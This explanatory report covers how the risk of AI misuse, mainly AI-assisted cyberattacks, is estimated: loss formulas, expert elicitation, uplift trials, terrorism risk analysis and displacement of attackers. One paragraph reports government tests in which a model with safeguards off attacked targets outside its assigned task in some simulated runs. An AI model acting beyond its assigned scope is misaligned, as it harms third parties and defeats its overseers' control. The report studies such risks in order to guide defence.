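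In the same month, outages hit Microsoft, American air traffic, banks and the NSA. Officials told Congress that maintenance and technical changes had caused them, according to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*. Some of that maintenance was meant to protect against attacks. In Fox 5 DC's *Top security officials face tough questions over widespread tech outages*, the former White House official Ari Schwartz said that companies were using AI to find bugs and installing the fixes so quickly that they broke their systems. *Part 1*, from the opinion newsletter AND Magazine, reports that the Director of National Intelligence later linked the NSA outage to an emergency fix of this kind. If so, a warning about attacks can cause disruption even if no attack happens.

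Smaller events can help test the forecast before any disaster. Attar and Habib report that the average time between the disclosure of a software weakness and its first use by attackers has fallen from a month to 11 days, which supports their claim that attackers are getting faster. But AND Magazine quotes written testimony from the Homeland Security Secretary that Iranian attacks on American infrastructure have historically had "localized and minimally disruptive effects".

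A single quiet year would say little about Bridgewater's estimate. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of a destabilising attack at 5% a year, and an observer thinks Bridgewater and the sceptic are equally likely to be right. A year without an attack has a probability of 67% on Bridgewater's estimate and 95% on the sceptic's, so the observer should then favour the sceptic only slightly:

95 ÷ (95 + 67) = 59%

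After an attack, the observer would put the probability that Bridgewater was right at 87%. After three consecutive years without an attack, the observer would put the probability that the sceptic was right at 74%, but only if the defences had stayed the same. If companies had repaired their software during those years, the observer would need to know how many attacks the repairs had stopped.

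## How is the risk of AI misuse estimated?

Analysts usually estimate misuse risk by multiplying how often attacks succeed by how much damage each success does. The US government recommended a version of this calculation for its own computers in 1979, and in December 2025 researchers applied a more elaborate version to cyberattacks that use AI. Reliable numbers for this calculation are hard to find, because criminals don't report their failed attacks and tests of AI models don't measure crime.

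### Expected annual loss

The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (FIPS 65, 1979) gave federal agencies a procedure for the risk analyses that the government had begun to require. The procedure came from Robert Courtney, then at IBM, whose survey of computer losses attributed most of them to errors. A team of staff estimated what would happen if somebody altered, destroyed or disclosed each of the agency's data files, or if the computer was unavailable. The team focused more on the damage than on its cause, so it could compare fraud, typing mistakes and floods in dollars per year.

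Team members didn't need exact figures. They chose the nearest factor of ten from two scales, each numbered from 1 to 8. The impact scale (i) ran from $10 to $100 million, and the frequency scale (f) ran from once in 300 years to 100 times a day. The expected annual loss was then:

impact in dollars = 10^i

frequency per year = 10^(f − 3) ÷ 3

expected annual loss = 10^(i + f − 3) ÷ 3

A loss of $100,000 has an impact score of 5, and an event that happens once in 100 days has a frequency score of 4. The expected annual loss is therefore 10^6 ÷ 3, or about $333,000, which the Bureau's table rounds to $300,000.

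Managers used the result to choose safeguards. In one of the Bureau's examples, a measure that costs $10,000 a year prevents $34,000 of expected losses, and a second costs $17,000 and prevents $42,000. The second saves slightly more, $25,000 against $24,000, but a manager with a small budget might reasonably buy the first. The Bureau recommended using dollar values even for harms such as a career ruined by leaked records. It argued that people could more easily estimate such a loss to the nearest factor of ten than give an exact figure.

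The Bureau's advice on estimating the frequency of a crime that has never happened shows how much depended on judgement. In its example, between 100 and 1,000 people know how to redirect government cheques to another address undetected. The Bureau reasoned that this fraud should happen much more often than once in 30 years and probably much less often than once in ten days, which left a choice between once in three years and once in 100 days. It advised the team to choose the lower frequency if only one or two hundred people knew how to do it, and the higher one if nearly a thousand did or if managers tolerated some dishonesty. If each fraud costs $10,000, the expected annual loss is about $3,000 at the lower frequency and $30,000 at the higher.

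The Bureau thought that estimates within a factor of ten were accurate enough in most cases. But expected annual loss is impact multiplied by frequency, so if a team's figures for both are ten times too high, its expected loss is a hundred times too high. The team may then buy safeguards that cost far more than they save.

Soo Hoo's working paper *How Much Is Enough?* (2000) raises a different objection, that a single figure can't distinguish frequent small losses from rare catastrophes. In the Bureau's table, a $100 loss that happens ten times a day and a $100 million loss that happens once in 300 years both come to $300,000 a year. An agency can pay for the first out of its ordinary budget, but the second might destroy it. Soo Hoo also noted that the measure never became an official standard, although many later designers of risk models treated it as one. The paper's abstract describes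 the first generation of risk modellers as caught in "an endless web of assessment, disagreement, and gridlock".

Poor data weakened the results of his own attempt, despite its better method. He built a model that made its uncertainties explicit and used the public figures on computer crime. It recommended only the cheapest additional safeguards, a conclusion he called very weak because many experts believed that the public figures greatly understated the problem. A reader called Adam, who had co-written a book on information security, complained in a comment on the security writer Bruce Schneier's post *ANSI Cyberrisk Calculation Guide* (2008) that people had been making up the numbers for 30 years. He thought the evidence for both the size and the probability of losses lay somewhere between "no data and awful data".

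### Building a scenario

Researchers at SaferAI and elsewhere have returned to the calculation for AI, in more detail and with more attention to uncertainty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack. AI companies usually test what a model can do and add protections when it passes a threshold. The researchers objected to this practice, arguing that capability is only a source of risk and that a company can't know how much its protections reduce the risk if it never measures the risk itself.

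An analyst using their method starts with a scenario, which combines a threat actor, a target and a way of attacking. One scenario is a gang of about ten experienced criminals who break into a small firm through its website, steal and lock its files, and demand about $100,000. The analyst then multiplies four quantities:

expected annual loss = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

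This is the formula from the start of the report, with the number of attempts split in two. The split is useful because AI could draw in people who would otherwise never have tried, or let existing criminals attack more often, and estimating each effect requires different evidence.

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the chances that its steps succeed. Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assumed that an attack fails if any necessary step fails. In an invented example, five steps that each succeed 80% of the time give an overall chance of 33%. If AI raises each step to 90%, the overall chance rises to 59%, so small improvements at every step can produce a large overall improvement. But if four steps already succeed 95% of the time and the fifth only 10%, raising the four easy steps to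 100% increases the overall chance only from 8% to 10%, whereas doubling the hard step's chance doubles the overall chance. An AI model that is excellent at most steps may therefore add little if it can't help with the hardest one.

The next step is to set a baseline, the values for a world in which attackers get negligible help from AI. The researchers took these from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly covering the previous two or three years, and one specialist checked each scenario. The sources often gave very different values for the same quantity. Attackers rarely describe failed attempts, and victims can report only the attacks they notice. Some damage figures may also have the errors that make loss surveys unreliable. An estimate of the expected loss with AI can't be more reliable than the baseline it starts from, but the ratio of that loss to the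 baseline loss may be, if the same error affects both.

### Turning test scores into estimates

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers measured how capable a model is with two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real software weaknesses for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers then asked how many criminals would attack, how often, and how successfully if AI could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

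Real models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result the researchers used came from an OpenAI coding agent that had solved five tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st of 47 in difficulty. They added these ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, the largest such total below 113, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually solved only two of those 14, along with three harder tasks. The researchers acknowledged that the procedure was imperfect, and it's hard to see how any single score could describe such uneven ability.

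Nobody has data that connect benchmark scores to crime, so the researchers asked experts to estimate the link. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop and gave a second set of estimates. Each scenario needed about 50 estimates from each expert in each round, so the nine experts covered only the ransomware attack on a small firm. For the other scenarios, the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds.

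The last step is a simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, multiplies the values together and records the result. After it has done this many times, the results show how likely different levels of loss would be if the experts were right about their own uncertainty. For open-ended quantities such as the number of actors, the simulation uses a distribution with this average:

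average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose an expert thinks there are probably 200 actors, but there could be as few as 100 or as many as 2,000. The average is (100 + 800 + 2,000) ÷ 6, or about 483, more than twice the best guess. A high upper limit can therefore affect the answer more than the best guess does.

### What the models found

Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers had unrestricted access to the best AI of October 2025.

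| Attacker | Attack | Estimated change in expected loss with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing, then altering an invoice | Up, the largest rise of the nine |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Theft of data using purchased passwords | Up |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Phishing for passwords to sell | Up |
| Gang of about ten with up to $1 million | Flooding a website with traffic | Up |
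| Gang of about ten with about $1 million | Ransomware against a small firm | Up |
| Gang of about ten with about $1 million | Ransomware against a large firm | Down |
| Leading cyber-capable institution | Power cuts at a regional electricity company | Up |
| Leading cyber-capable institution | Power cuts at a large electricity company | Up |
| Top cyber unit of a leading state | Spying on a weapons manufacturer | Down |

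Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they already expected AI to make some difference, so they were likely to find increases in most of them. Their finding of increases in seven of nine scenarios is therefore not an estimate of how much cybercrime AI assists. The largest estimated effect was for phishing, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so that estimate depends on scores that have little to do with the crime.

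The two decreases are probably due partly to the method. Claude argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible, but it also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline. In the invented example above, suppose the estimate with AI is most likely 220 actors, with a range from 150 to 400. The best guess has risen from 200 to 220, but the average has fallen from 483 to 238 because the range no longer includes 2,000. Because of this effect, which the researchers identified themselves, the fall in expected losses from espionage is poor evidence that AI hinders spies.

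No single one of the four quantities was the main reason for the increase in all nine scenarios. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, partly because, in the simulated experts' reasoning, frequent attacks would attract the police. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI. When the researchers assumed a more capable AI that could solve the hardest tasks they used from both benchmarks, expected losses rose further and the estimates became less certain.

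The human experts disagreed most about quantities that have no upper limit, such as the number of actors and the damage per attack. Their disagreement over the number of actors grew as the assumed AI became more capable. Some thought the main barrier to joining a ransomware gang was not technical, since the LockBit group had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin, which AI can't supply. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old, publicly available code. The reply was that victims pay only criminals known for carrying out threats. The experts also disagreed about whether gangs that could attack more often would want to, given the greater risk of arrest.

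The researchers tested whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group average. The correlations between width and distance ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts were confident even when they were far from the group. One expert gave a value for attacks with AI that was a third of the baseline, without indicating that AI would reduce it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The correlations don't show who was right, because the whole group may have been wrong.

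In the small-firm scenario, Claude's probability estimates were close to the human ones, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities with no upper limit, its estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when estimates are multiplied. If three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 of the human figure, or about one thirty-seventh. In the full simulation, some of the increases that human experts expected were more than ten times as large as Claude's. The other eight scenarios had no human estimates to compare with, so they may considerably understate the effect of AI.

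Murray and colleagues advised against using their exact figures for decisions. They thought the figures were more useful for setting priorities, and published them partly so that critics could identify the specific numbers they disagreed with. Figures make disagreement easier to spot than a warning that AI "significantly" increases risk, which two people can accept while imagining very different amounts.

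### Which input matters most

An example with invented numbers shows how the four quantities interact. Suppose that 200 actors each make five attempts a year, that 2% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs $1 million:

200 × 5 × 2% × $1 million = $20 million a year

Now suppose that AI multiplies the number of actors by 1.25, attempts by 2 and the chance of success by 1.5, and leaves the damage unchanged:

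250 × 10 × 3% × $1 million = $75 million a year

The expected loss is 3.75 times as high, although no single input has more than doubled. The increase in attempts has the largest effect. Without it, the total would be $37.5 million. The total would be $50 million without the higher chance of success, and $60 million without the extra actors.

When inputs are multiplied together, a 10% change in any one of them changes the result by 10%, so the formula doesn't make one input more important than another. The estimate varies most with the input that the analyst knows least about. The table below varies one input at a time, within invented but plausible limits, and keeps the others at the values that give $75 million.

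| Input | Range | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier for the number of actors | 1 to 1.5 | $60 million to $90 million |
| Multiplier for the chance of success | 1.2 to 2 | $60 million to $100 million |
| Multiplier for attempts per actor | 1 to 5 | $37.5 million to $187.5 million |
| Damage per success | $0.3 million to $10 million | $22.5 million to $750 million |

The number of attempts is the most important of the three changes that AI makes, but damage per success has the largest effect on the total and is the input most likely to have a heavy tail. If one success in a hundred costs $500 million and the other 99 cost $1 million each, the average damage is about $6 million and the expected annual loss is about $450 million.

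The ratio of losses with AI to losses without it is less sensitive to the damage figure than the total is. Expected losses without AI would also rise, to about $120 million, so losses with AI would still be 3.75 times as high. An analyst who doesn't trust the damage figure can therefore still estimate the relative effect of AI, provided that AI doesn't change the kind of target that criminals choose. It might, and Murray and colleagues looked for a move to larger victims. They found no clear sign of one for ransomware and mixed results for electricity companies.

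They also recognised that experts struggle to estimate extreme losses by intuition, and suggested modelling them separately. A decision-maker may care more about the chance of losing over $1 billion than about the average loss. The simulation can calculate that chance, and reporting it would answer Soo Hoo's objection to the 1979 method. However, the figure would depend on the part of the distribution with the weakest evidence.

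### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a system depends on what the analyst compares it with. In the example, AI as a whole adds $55 million a year to a baseline of $20 million. If criminals already use older models that bring the total to $65 million, a new model that raises it to $75 million adds only $10 million.

Both figures are correct, but they suit different decisions. A company deciding whether to release a model needs the second, because criminals could still use older models if it withheld this one. A government deciding how much to spend on police and cybersecurity needs the first, because victims lose the same amount of money whichever model criminals use.

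Relying only on the second figure can hide a large increase. Suppose five releases from different companies each add $11 million, raising the total from $20 million to $75 million. Each company can accurately report that its own model made a modest difference, and none has to account for the full $55 million. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping a baseline with negligible help from AI. Their figures therefore can't show what one company's next release would add unless an analyst runs the calculation twice, once with the best model already available to criminals and once with the new one.

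They also assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI and that safeguards stop none of them. They defend the second assumption by pointing out that determined users can still get round the restrictions on leading models. The method could include a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, and this factor will matter more if safeguards improve. For now, the results better describe how much risk AI could add than how much it does.

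Another difficulty is that multipliers don't work when the baseline is zero, because any number times zero is zero. If amateurs never attack nuclear facilities now, the analyst has to guess an absolute number for how many would do so with AI. This matters for comparing misuse with machine failure. Murray and colleagues intend the general method to cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons, but loss of control has no record of past disasters from which to estimate a baseline.

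### Measuring uplift directly

A randomised trial can measure uplift without relying on experts' guesses. Researchers divide volunteers at random into two groups, give one group access to AI, and compare how many people in each complete a task. Because the assignment is random, any initial difference in skill between the groups is due to chance, which researchers can account for statistically.

Hong and colleagues reported such a trial in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

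This is evidence against the view that AI had already made difficult laboratory work easy for beginners. It isn't good evidence that AI had no effect, because very few people succeeded in either group. The percentages fit four successes among 77 people with AI and five among 76 without it. For those counts, a standard 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a completion rate about 9 percentage points lower with AI to one about 6 points higher. As a ratio, the interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so AI could have greatly reduced a novice's chance of success or more than doubled it.

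A larger trial could narrow this range. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. Detecting smaller effects would take far more people, and even a small effect could matter if enough people tried. Researchers could also learn more from the same volunteers by dividing the work into stages and recording how far each person gets, though progress through the early stages matters less if everybody fails at the last.

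The trial also provides little evidence about people with scientific training, who might gain more from AI because they can recognise its mistakes, or less because they already know the answers. Murray and colleagues prefer controlled studies of uplift to expert opinion where such studies are possible. But they point out that nobody can recruit a leading state's best hackers for a realistic trial, and that a trial can test only the models that exist when it takes place. The models used in Hong's trial were more than half a year old when the results appeared.

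The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests what AI models can do by themselves. The Next Web (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reported on the institute's trials of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

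The rate was more than four times as high for Astra, a much clearer difference than in the laboratory trial. But it doesn't measure uplift, because no group of people attempted the same attack without AI. It is also hard to interpret as a measure of misuse, because nobody had asked either model to carry out the attack. A low rate could mean that a model was unable to do it or that it stayed within its instructions. If a criminal ordered the attack, the chance of success could be higher than 29.2%, but real defenders and OpenAI's safeguards could make it much lower.

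### From capability to crime

Of the four quantities, a capability test helps an analyst estimate the chance of success and perhaps how many attempts a criminal could make in a week. It doesn't show how many people want to commit the crime, whether it would pay better than what they already do, or how they would collect the money. A test of malicious software in the 1990s, for example, would not have shown that ransomware gangs still lacked a safe way to collect payment.

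Test conditions also differ from real attacks. A benchmark task has a known solution and usually no defender who notices and responds. Murray and colleagues leave new defences out of their estimates because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. If defenders use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers do, successful attacks could fall even as benchmark scores rise. The method also has to account for criminals who switch targets when one becomes harder to attack.

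A model's failure on a test is somewhat more informative than its success. If a model repeatedly fails at a necessary step of a crime, even when skilled testers try to make it succeed, it probably won't help a criminal much with that step. If it succeeds, the crime has become easier to commit but may remain rare. A failure is no longer reassuring once somebody releases a better model or finds a better way to use the old one.

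Adoption could make an even larger difference than capability. The earlier example had 200 actors who each made five attempts a year. If only one in five of them uses AI and no newcomers arrive, the 40 users make ten attempts each with a 3% chance of success, so they succeed 12 times a year. The other 160 succeed 16 times, for a total of 28 successes and $28 million. The total in the earlier example was $75 million, with equally capable AI. On the criminal forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, even offenders who discussed AI often kept to methods they already knew, so assuming that everyone uses it fully probably overstated adoption in 2025.

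Analysts can test these estimates against later crime figures. Murray and colleagues say, for example, that if a model predicts ten times as much damage but actual losses show no effect, the analyst should look for the mistake. Large predicted increases are the easiest to check. If successful attacks rose from 20 a year to 75, investigators would almost certainly notice. A rise from 20 to 28 is much harder to detect, because even if the underlying risk stayed the same, there would be 28 or more successes in about one year in twenty by chance.

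## How should effort be divided when attackers adapt?

Money spent on stopping attackers can save less than it first appears to, because attackers adapt. A thief may respond to a new lock by trying the window, waiting until the house is empty or robbing the neighbours instead. A company that buys a backup system, however, can still estimate next year's disk failures from the record of similar disks, because the backup limits the damage without changing the failure rate. An analyst who divides a budget between misuse and machine failure has to allow for this difference.

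Khouzani, Malacaria and colleagues modelled how a company should invest in cybersecurity. They call a threat "passive" if the attempts don't depend on the company's defences and "reactive" if attackers adapt to them. Some human threats are passive. For example, a fraudster who sends the same email to ten million addresses won't notice that one company has installed a better filter.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

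Risk analysts argued about this problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to decide which targets to protect. One common method multiplied three numbers:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage from a successful attack. The misuse formula in the previous section has the same structure.

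Cox objected in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) that the formula doesn't adjust for correlations between the three numbers. Suppose a warehouse has a guard on half of all nights, and burglars succeed 10% of the time when he is there and 90% of the time when he isn't. Multiplying ten attempts a year by the average success rate of 50% gives five burglaries. But burglars who watch the warehouse will come only on unguarded nights, and ten attempts will produce nine burglaries.

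Cox also pointed out that risks estimated this way can't simply be added together. If a company keeps two copies of a secret design, a spy who has stolen one gains nothing from the other, so adding the two risks can count one loss twice. His objection about budgets matters more for weighing misuse against machine failure. A risk score measures the size of a risk, but a manager needs to know how much of that risk a given amount of money would remove.

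He also found the numbers ambiguous. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, later described an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success is high enough for him. A patient attacker might wait for 90%, while an impatient one might settle for 50%. The chance that an attack succeeds therefore depends on the attacker's patience, which the formula leaves out.

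In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a bioterrorism risk assessment covering 28 biological agents. It used an event tree, a diagram that follows an attack from the decision to launch it, through the choice of agent and target, to the casualties. Experts supplied a probability for every branch, including those representing the terrorists' decisions. Event trees came from the study of reactor accidents and storm damage, where no attacker chooses what happens next.

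A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment at the department's request. In 2008 it concluded that the probability of each terrorist decision should be "an output of analysis, not an input". If the government buys anthrax vaccine, for example, an anthrax attack should become less likely in the model and other attacks more likely. The committee also found mathematical errors and disease models that required data nobody had. It recommended that officials not use the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it.

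The committee suggested several replacements. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes one with three stages. The government invests in defences that terrorists can see, the terrorists choose the most damaging attack still open to them, and the government then limits the damage with the defences it has bought.

Five committee members, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), used the attacks of 2001 to illustrate their criticism in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. They argued that experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as a target and planes as weapons, and that multiplying these probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is weak, because any one detailed plot should have a low probability beforehand,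 and an analyst can add up the risks of all the plots in the tree. The stronger criticism is that the tree's probabilities stay the same when the defences change.

DHS (2008) rejected the main criticisms. It argued that its numbers already reflected an intelligent adversary because its experts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities. It also objected that the committee's models assumed terrorists would know which attack does the most damage, when the government's own models couldn't always predict that. A realistic model would need data on the damage terrorists expect to do, which nobody had. DHS added that its own simpler analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities, but two analyses by the same department may share mistakes.

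Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended probabilistic methods in a 2010 article. As Brown and Cox quote them, they saw "no fundamental difference" between basing probabilities on current knowledge for terrorism and doing so for natural hazards or engineered systems. On this view, a probability expresses what an analyst believes given the present evidence, and an analyst can have beliefs about what a person will choose as well as about whether a pump will fail. Neither side was independent, since Brown and Cox had served on the council's committee and Steve Bennett, one of Ezell's co-authors, had managed the assessment that the committee criticised.

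Brown and Cox replied with examples in which a probability estimate becomes wrong once the attacker learns it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defenders may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they may not work. That leaves the third, so the attack the experts thought most likely has no chance of happening.

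Secrecy would prevent that, but their main example works even if the attacker never sees the estimates. He can attack city A, with a 30% chance of success, or city B, with a 60% chance, and a success kills a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts the deaths in either to 200,000. A simple analysis predicts an attack on B and protects B heavily. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60% chance that he learns it would and goes ahead, and a 40% chance that he turns to A. The expected numbers of lives saved are:

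protect B heavily: 60% × 900,000 = 540,000

protect both lightly: 60% × 800,000 + 40% × 30% × 800,000 = 576,000

The example shows that ignoring the attacker's research can lead to the wrong defence. But a defender who knows about the research can still use probabilities, by working out the 60% and 40% and putting them in an ordinary event tree. Brown and Cox (2011) insisted in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, their response to a letter from Ezell, that analysts can't take account of what terrorists know if the terrorists know more than the analysts do. That is true of the research's result, but the defender needs to know only that the research is possible. When even that is unclear, Brown and Cox sensibly advise considering every plausible set of probabilities and choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest.

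They also showed how past records can mislead, using these invented data:

| | Attack A: successes | Attack B: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the bottom row will strengthen the defences against A. That pushes attackers towards B, where each group succeeds about twice as often. If all of them switched, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%. The data don't explain why skilled attackers mostly chose A when B worked better, though perhaps A was cheaper. Crime statistics rarely separate skilled from unskilled offenders, so an analyst of AI misuse could easily make the same mistake as this defender.

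### Modelling the attacker's choice

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) combined statistical risk analysis with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people decide. Classical game theory generally assumes the players know a lot about one another's beliefs. Criminals and spies hide theirs, so in adversarial risk analysis the defender uses probabilities to describe what the attacker might want and believe. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2013) applied the method to a shipowner facing Somali pirates, and *Insider threat modeling* (2019) applied it to dishonest employees.

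When the attacker can see the defence before he acts, the calculation has four steps:

1. For each possible defence, the defender writes down a range for what each attack would be worth to the attacker and for how likely he would think it was to succeed.
2. A computer draws one value from each range, which together describe one possible attacker, and finds the attack with the highest expected gain for him.
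3. The computer repeats this thousands of times. The share of simulated attackers who choose an attack is the probability of that attack, given the defence.
4. The defender uses these probabilities to calculate the expected loss under each defence, and chooses the defence with the lowest.

In symbols, let d be a defence, a an attack and s an outcome. Each simulated attacker chooses the attack with the largest value of

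Σ U(a, s) × P(s | d, a)

where U is what the outcome is worth to him, P is how likely he thinks it is, and Σ means adding up over all outcomes. Both U and P vary from one simulated attacker to the next.

*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in modeling an opponent. Aleatory uncertainty concerns the outcome once both sides have chosen, such as whether a lock holds. Epistemic uncertainty concerns the opponent's aims, abilities and beliefs. Concept uncertainty concerns how the opponent makes decisions, since he may not calculate his expected gain.

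A small example with invented numbers can be solved by hand. A company has a payment system and a customer database, and can afford to protect only one of them. One thief will make one attempt this year, with a 40% chance of success against an unprotected target and a 10% chance against a protected one. A theft from the payment system costs the company $1 million and earns the thief the same amount. A theft of the database costs the company $3 million, mostly in compensation and legal bills. The company considers every sum from zero to $1.25 million equally likely as the price the thief could get for the data.

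If the company protects neither target, the thief prefers the database only when he can sell it for more than $1 million, which has a probability of 20%. The expected loss is:

80% × 40% × $1 million + 20% × 40% × $3 million = $560,000

An analyst who treats the 80% and 20% as fixed would then compare the two defences like this:

protect payments: 80% × 10% × $1 million + 20% × 40% × $3 million = $320,000

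protect database: 80% × 40% × $1 million + 20% × 10% × $3 million = $380,000

The analyst would protect the payment system. But a thief who sees this protection expects only $100,000 from the payment system (10% of $1 million), so he prefers the database whenever he can sell it for more than $250,000. The probability of that is 80%. If the company protects the database instead, he expects $400,000 from the payment system and at most $125,000 from the database, so he always attacks the payment system. The expected losses are therefore:

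protect payments: 20% × 10% × $1 million + 80% × 40% × $3 million = $980,000

protect database: 40% × $1 million = $400,000

The company should protect the database. Protecting the payment system would leave the company $420,000 worse off than doing nothing, because the thief would usually switch to the target where a theft hurts the company most.

This assumes that the thief notices the protection. If he notices it with probability q, and otherwise behaves as if there were none, the expected losses are:

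protect payments: $320,000 + q × $660,000

protect database: $380,000 + q × $20,000

The two are equal when q is about 9%, so the company should protect the database unless it is more than 90% sure that the thief won't notice.

The method still needs expert judgement, because somebody has to estimate what the data are worth to a thief. DHS's complaint about missing data applies here too. But an estimate of what attackers want is likely to stay accurate for longer than an estimate of what they will do. The price of stolen data probably doesn't change when one company moves its protection, whereas the probability of an attack on the payment system fell from 80% to 20%.

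### Why the larger risk need not get the larger budget

Adaptation can also change how a budget should be split between misuse and machine failure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that misuse costs $60 million a year, all of it through one route such as cloned-voice fraud, and that machine failure costs $40 million. The same sum of money could block 40% of the fraud or prevent 30% of the failures. If the fraudsters gave up when blocked, the savings would be $24 million from misuse and $12 million from machine failure. But suppose they recover three quarters of the blocked amount by switching to other methods, which criminologists call displacement:

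misuse: $60 million × 40% × (1 − 75%) = $6 million

machine failure: $40 million × 30% = $12 million

The money should now go to machine failure, although misuse is still the larger risk. The result depends on how much the attackers recover:

| Share of blocked losses that attackers recover | Net saving from misuse | Net saving from machine failure | Better use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $24 million | $12 million | Misuse |
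| 25% | $18 million | $12 million | Misuse |
| 50% | $12 million | $12 million | Equal |
| 75% | $6 million | $12 million | Machine failure |
| 100% | $0 | $12 million | Machine failure |
| 125% | −$6 million | $12 million | Machine failure |

The order reverses at 50%. Above 100%, the defence makes things worse, as protecting the payment system did.

A larger budget should usually be split, because each further sum spent on the same problem saves less than the one before. Suppose each sum blocks 40% of the remaining misuse or prevents 30% of the remaining failures, and that attackers always recover three quarters of what they lose. The first three sums spent on machine failure save $12 million, $8.4 million and $5.9 million. The first three spent on misuse save $6 million, $5.4 million and $4.9 million. A manager with one sum should spend it on machine failure. A manager with five should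 spend three on machine failure and two on misuse, which saves $37.7 million.

Splitting the five sums in proportion to the original risks would put three toward misuse and two toward machine failure. That split would be the best one if there were no displacement, and even with displacement it saves $36.7 million, only $1 million less than the best split. In this example, displacement therefore matters a lot to a manager with a small budget and much less to one with a large budget. A manager should also value separately any repair that stops both criminals and straying AI agents, since it reduces losses from both.

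The displacement rate depends on whose losses the analyst counts. If a bank's new checks drive fraudsters to a rival, the bank saves the full $24 million, but the public as a whole may save only $6 million. The bank and its regulator could both do the calculation correctly and still disagree about where to spend the money.

### How much crime actually moves

Criminologists have studied displacement mostly in burglary, car crime and other offences in public places. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to prevent crime by changing the places or situations in which it happened. They found displacement in 26% of their observations. In 27% they found the opposite, a fall in crime that the project hadn't targeted. In the 13 studies that allowed them to estimate the overall effect, the projects tended to prevent more crime than they displaced to other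 places.

The 26% measures how often researchers saw any displacement, not how much of the blocked crime moved, so it can't go into the table above. The 13 studies are more useful because they suggest that attackers usually recover less than 100%, which is a reason to keep putting effort into prevention. But they don't show whether the figure for AI misuse is above or below 50%.

Displacement could be higher online than on the street, because a fraudster can change victims by loading another list of phone numbers, while a burglar has to travel to an area he doesn't know. However, offenders on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied often kept to familiar methods, which suggests that many wouldn't switch quickly. Displacement is also harder to measure online. Researchers who study burglary can check the neighbouring streets, but a developer that bans a scam network can't see whether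 the scammers have moved to another company's model, so its own records will make displacement look lower than it is.

### Is a misaligned system a fault or an adversary?

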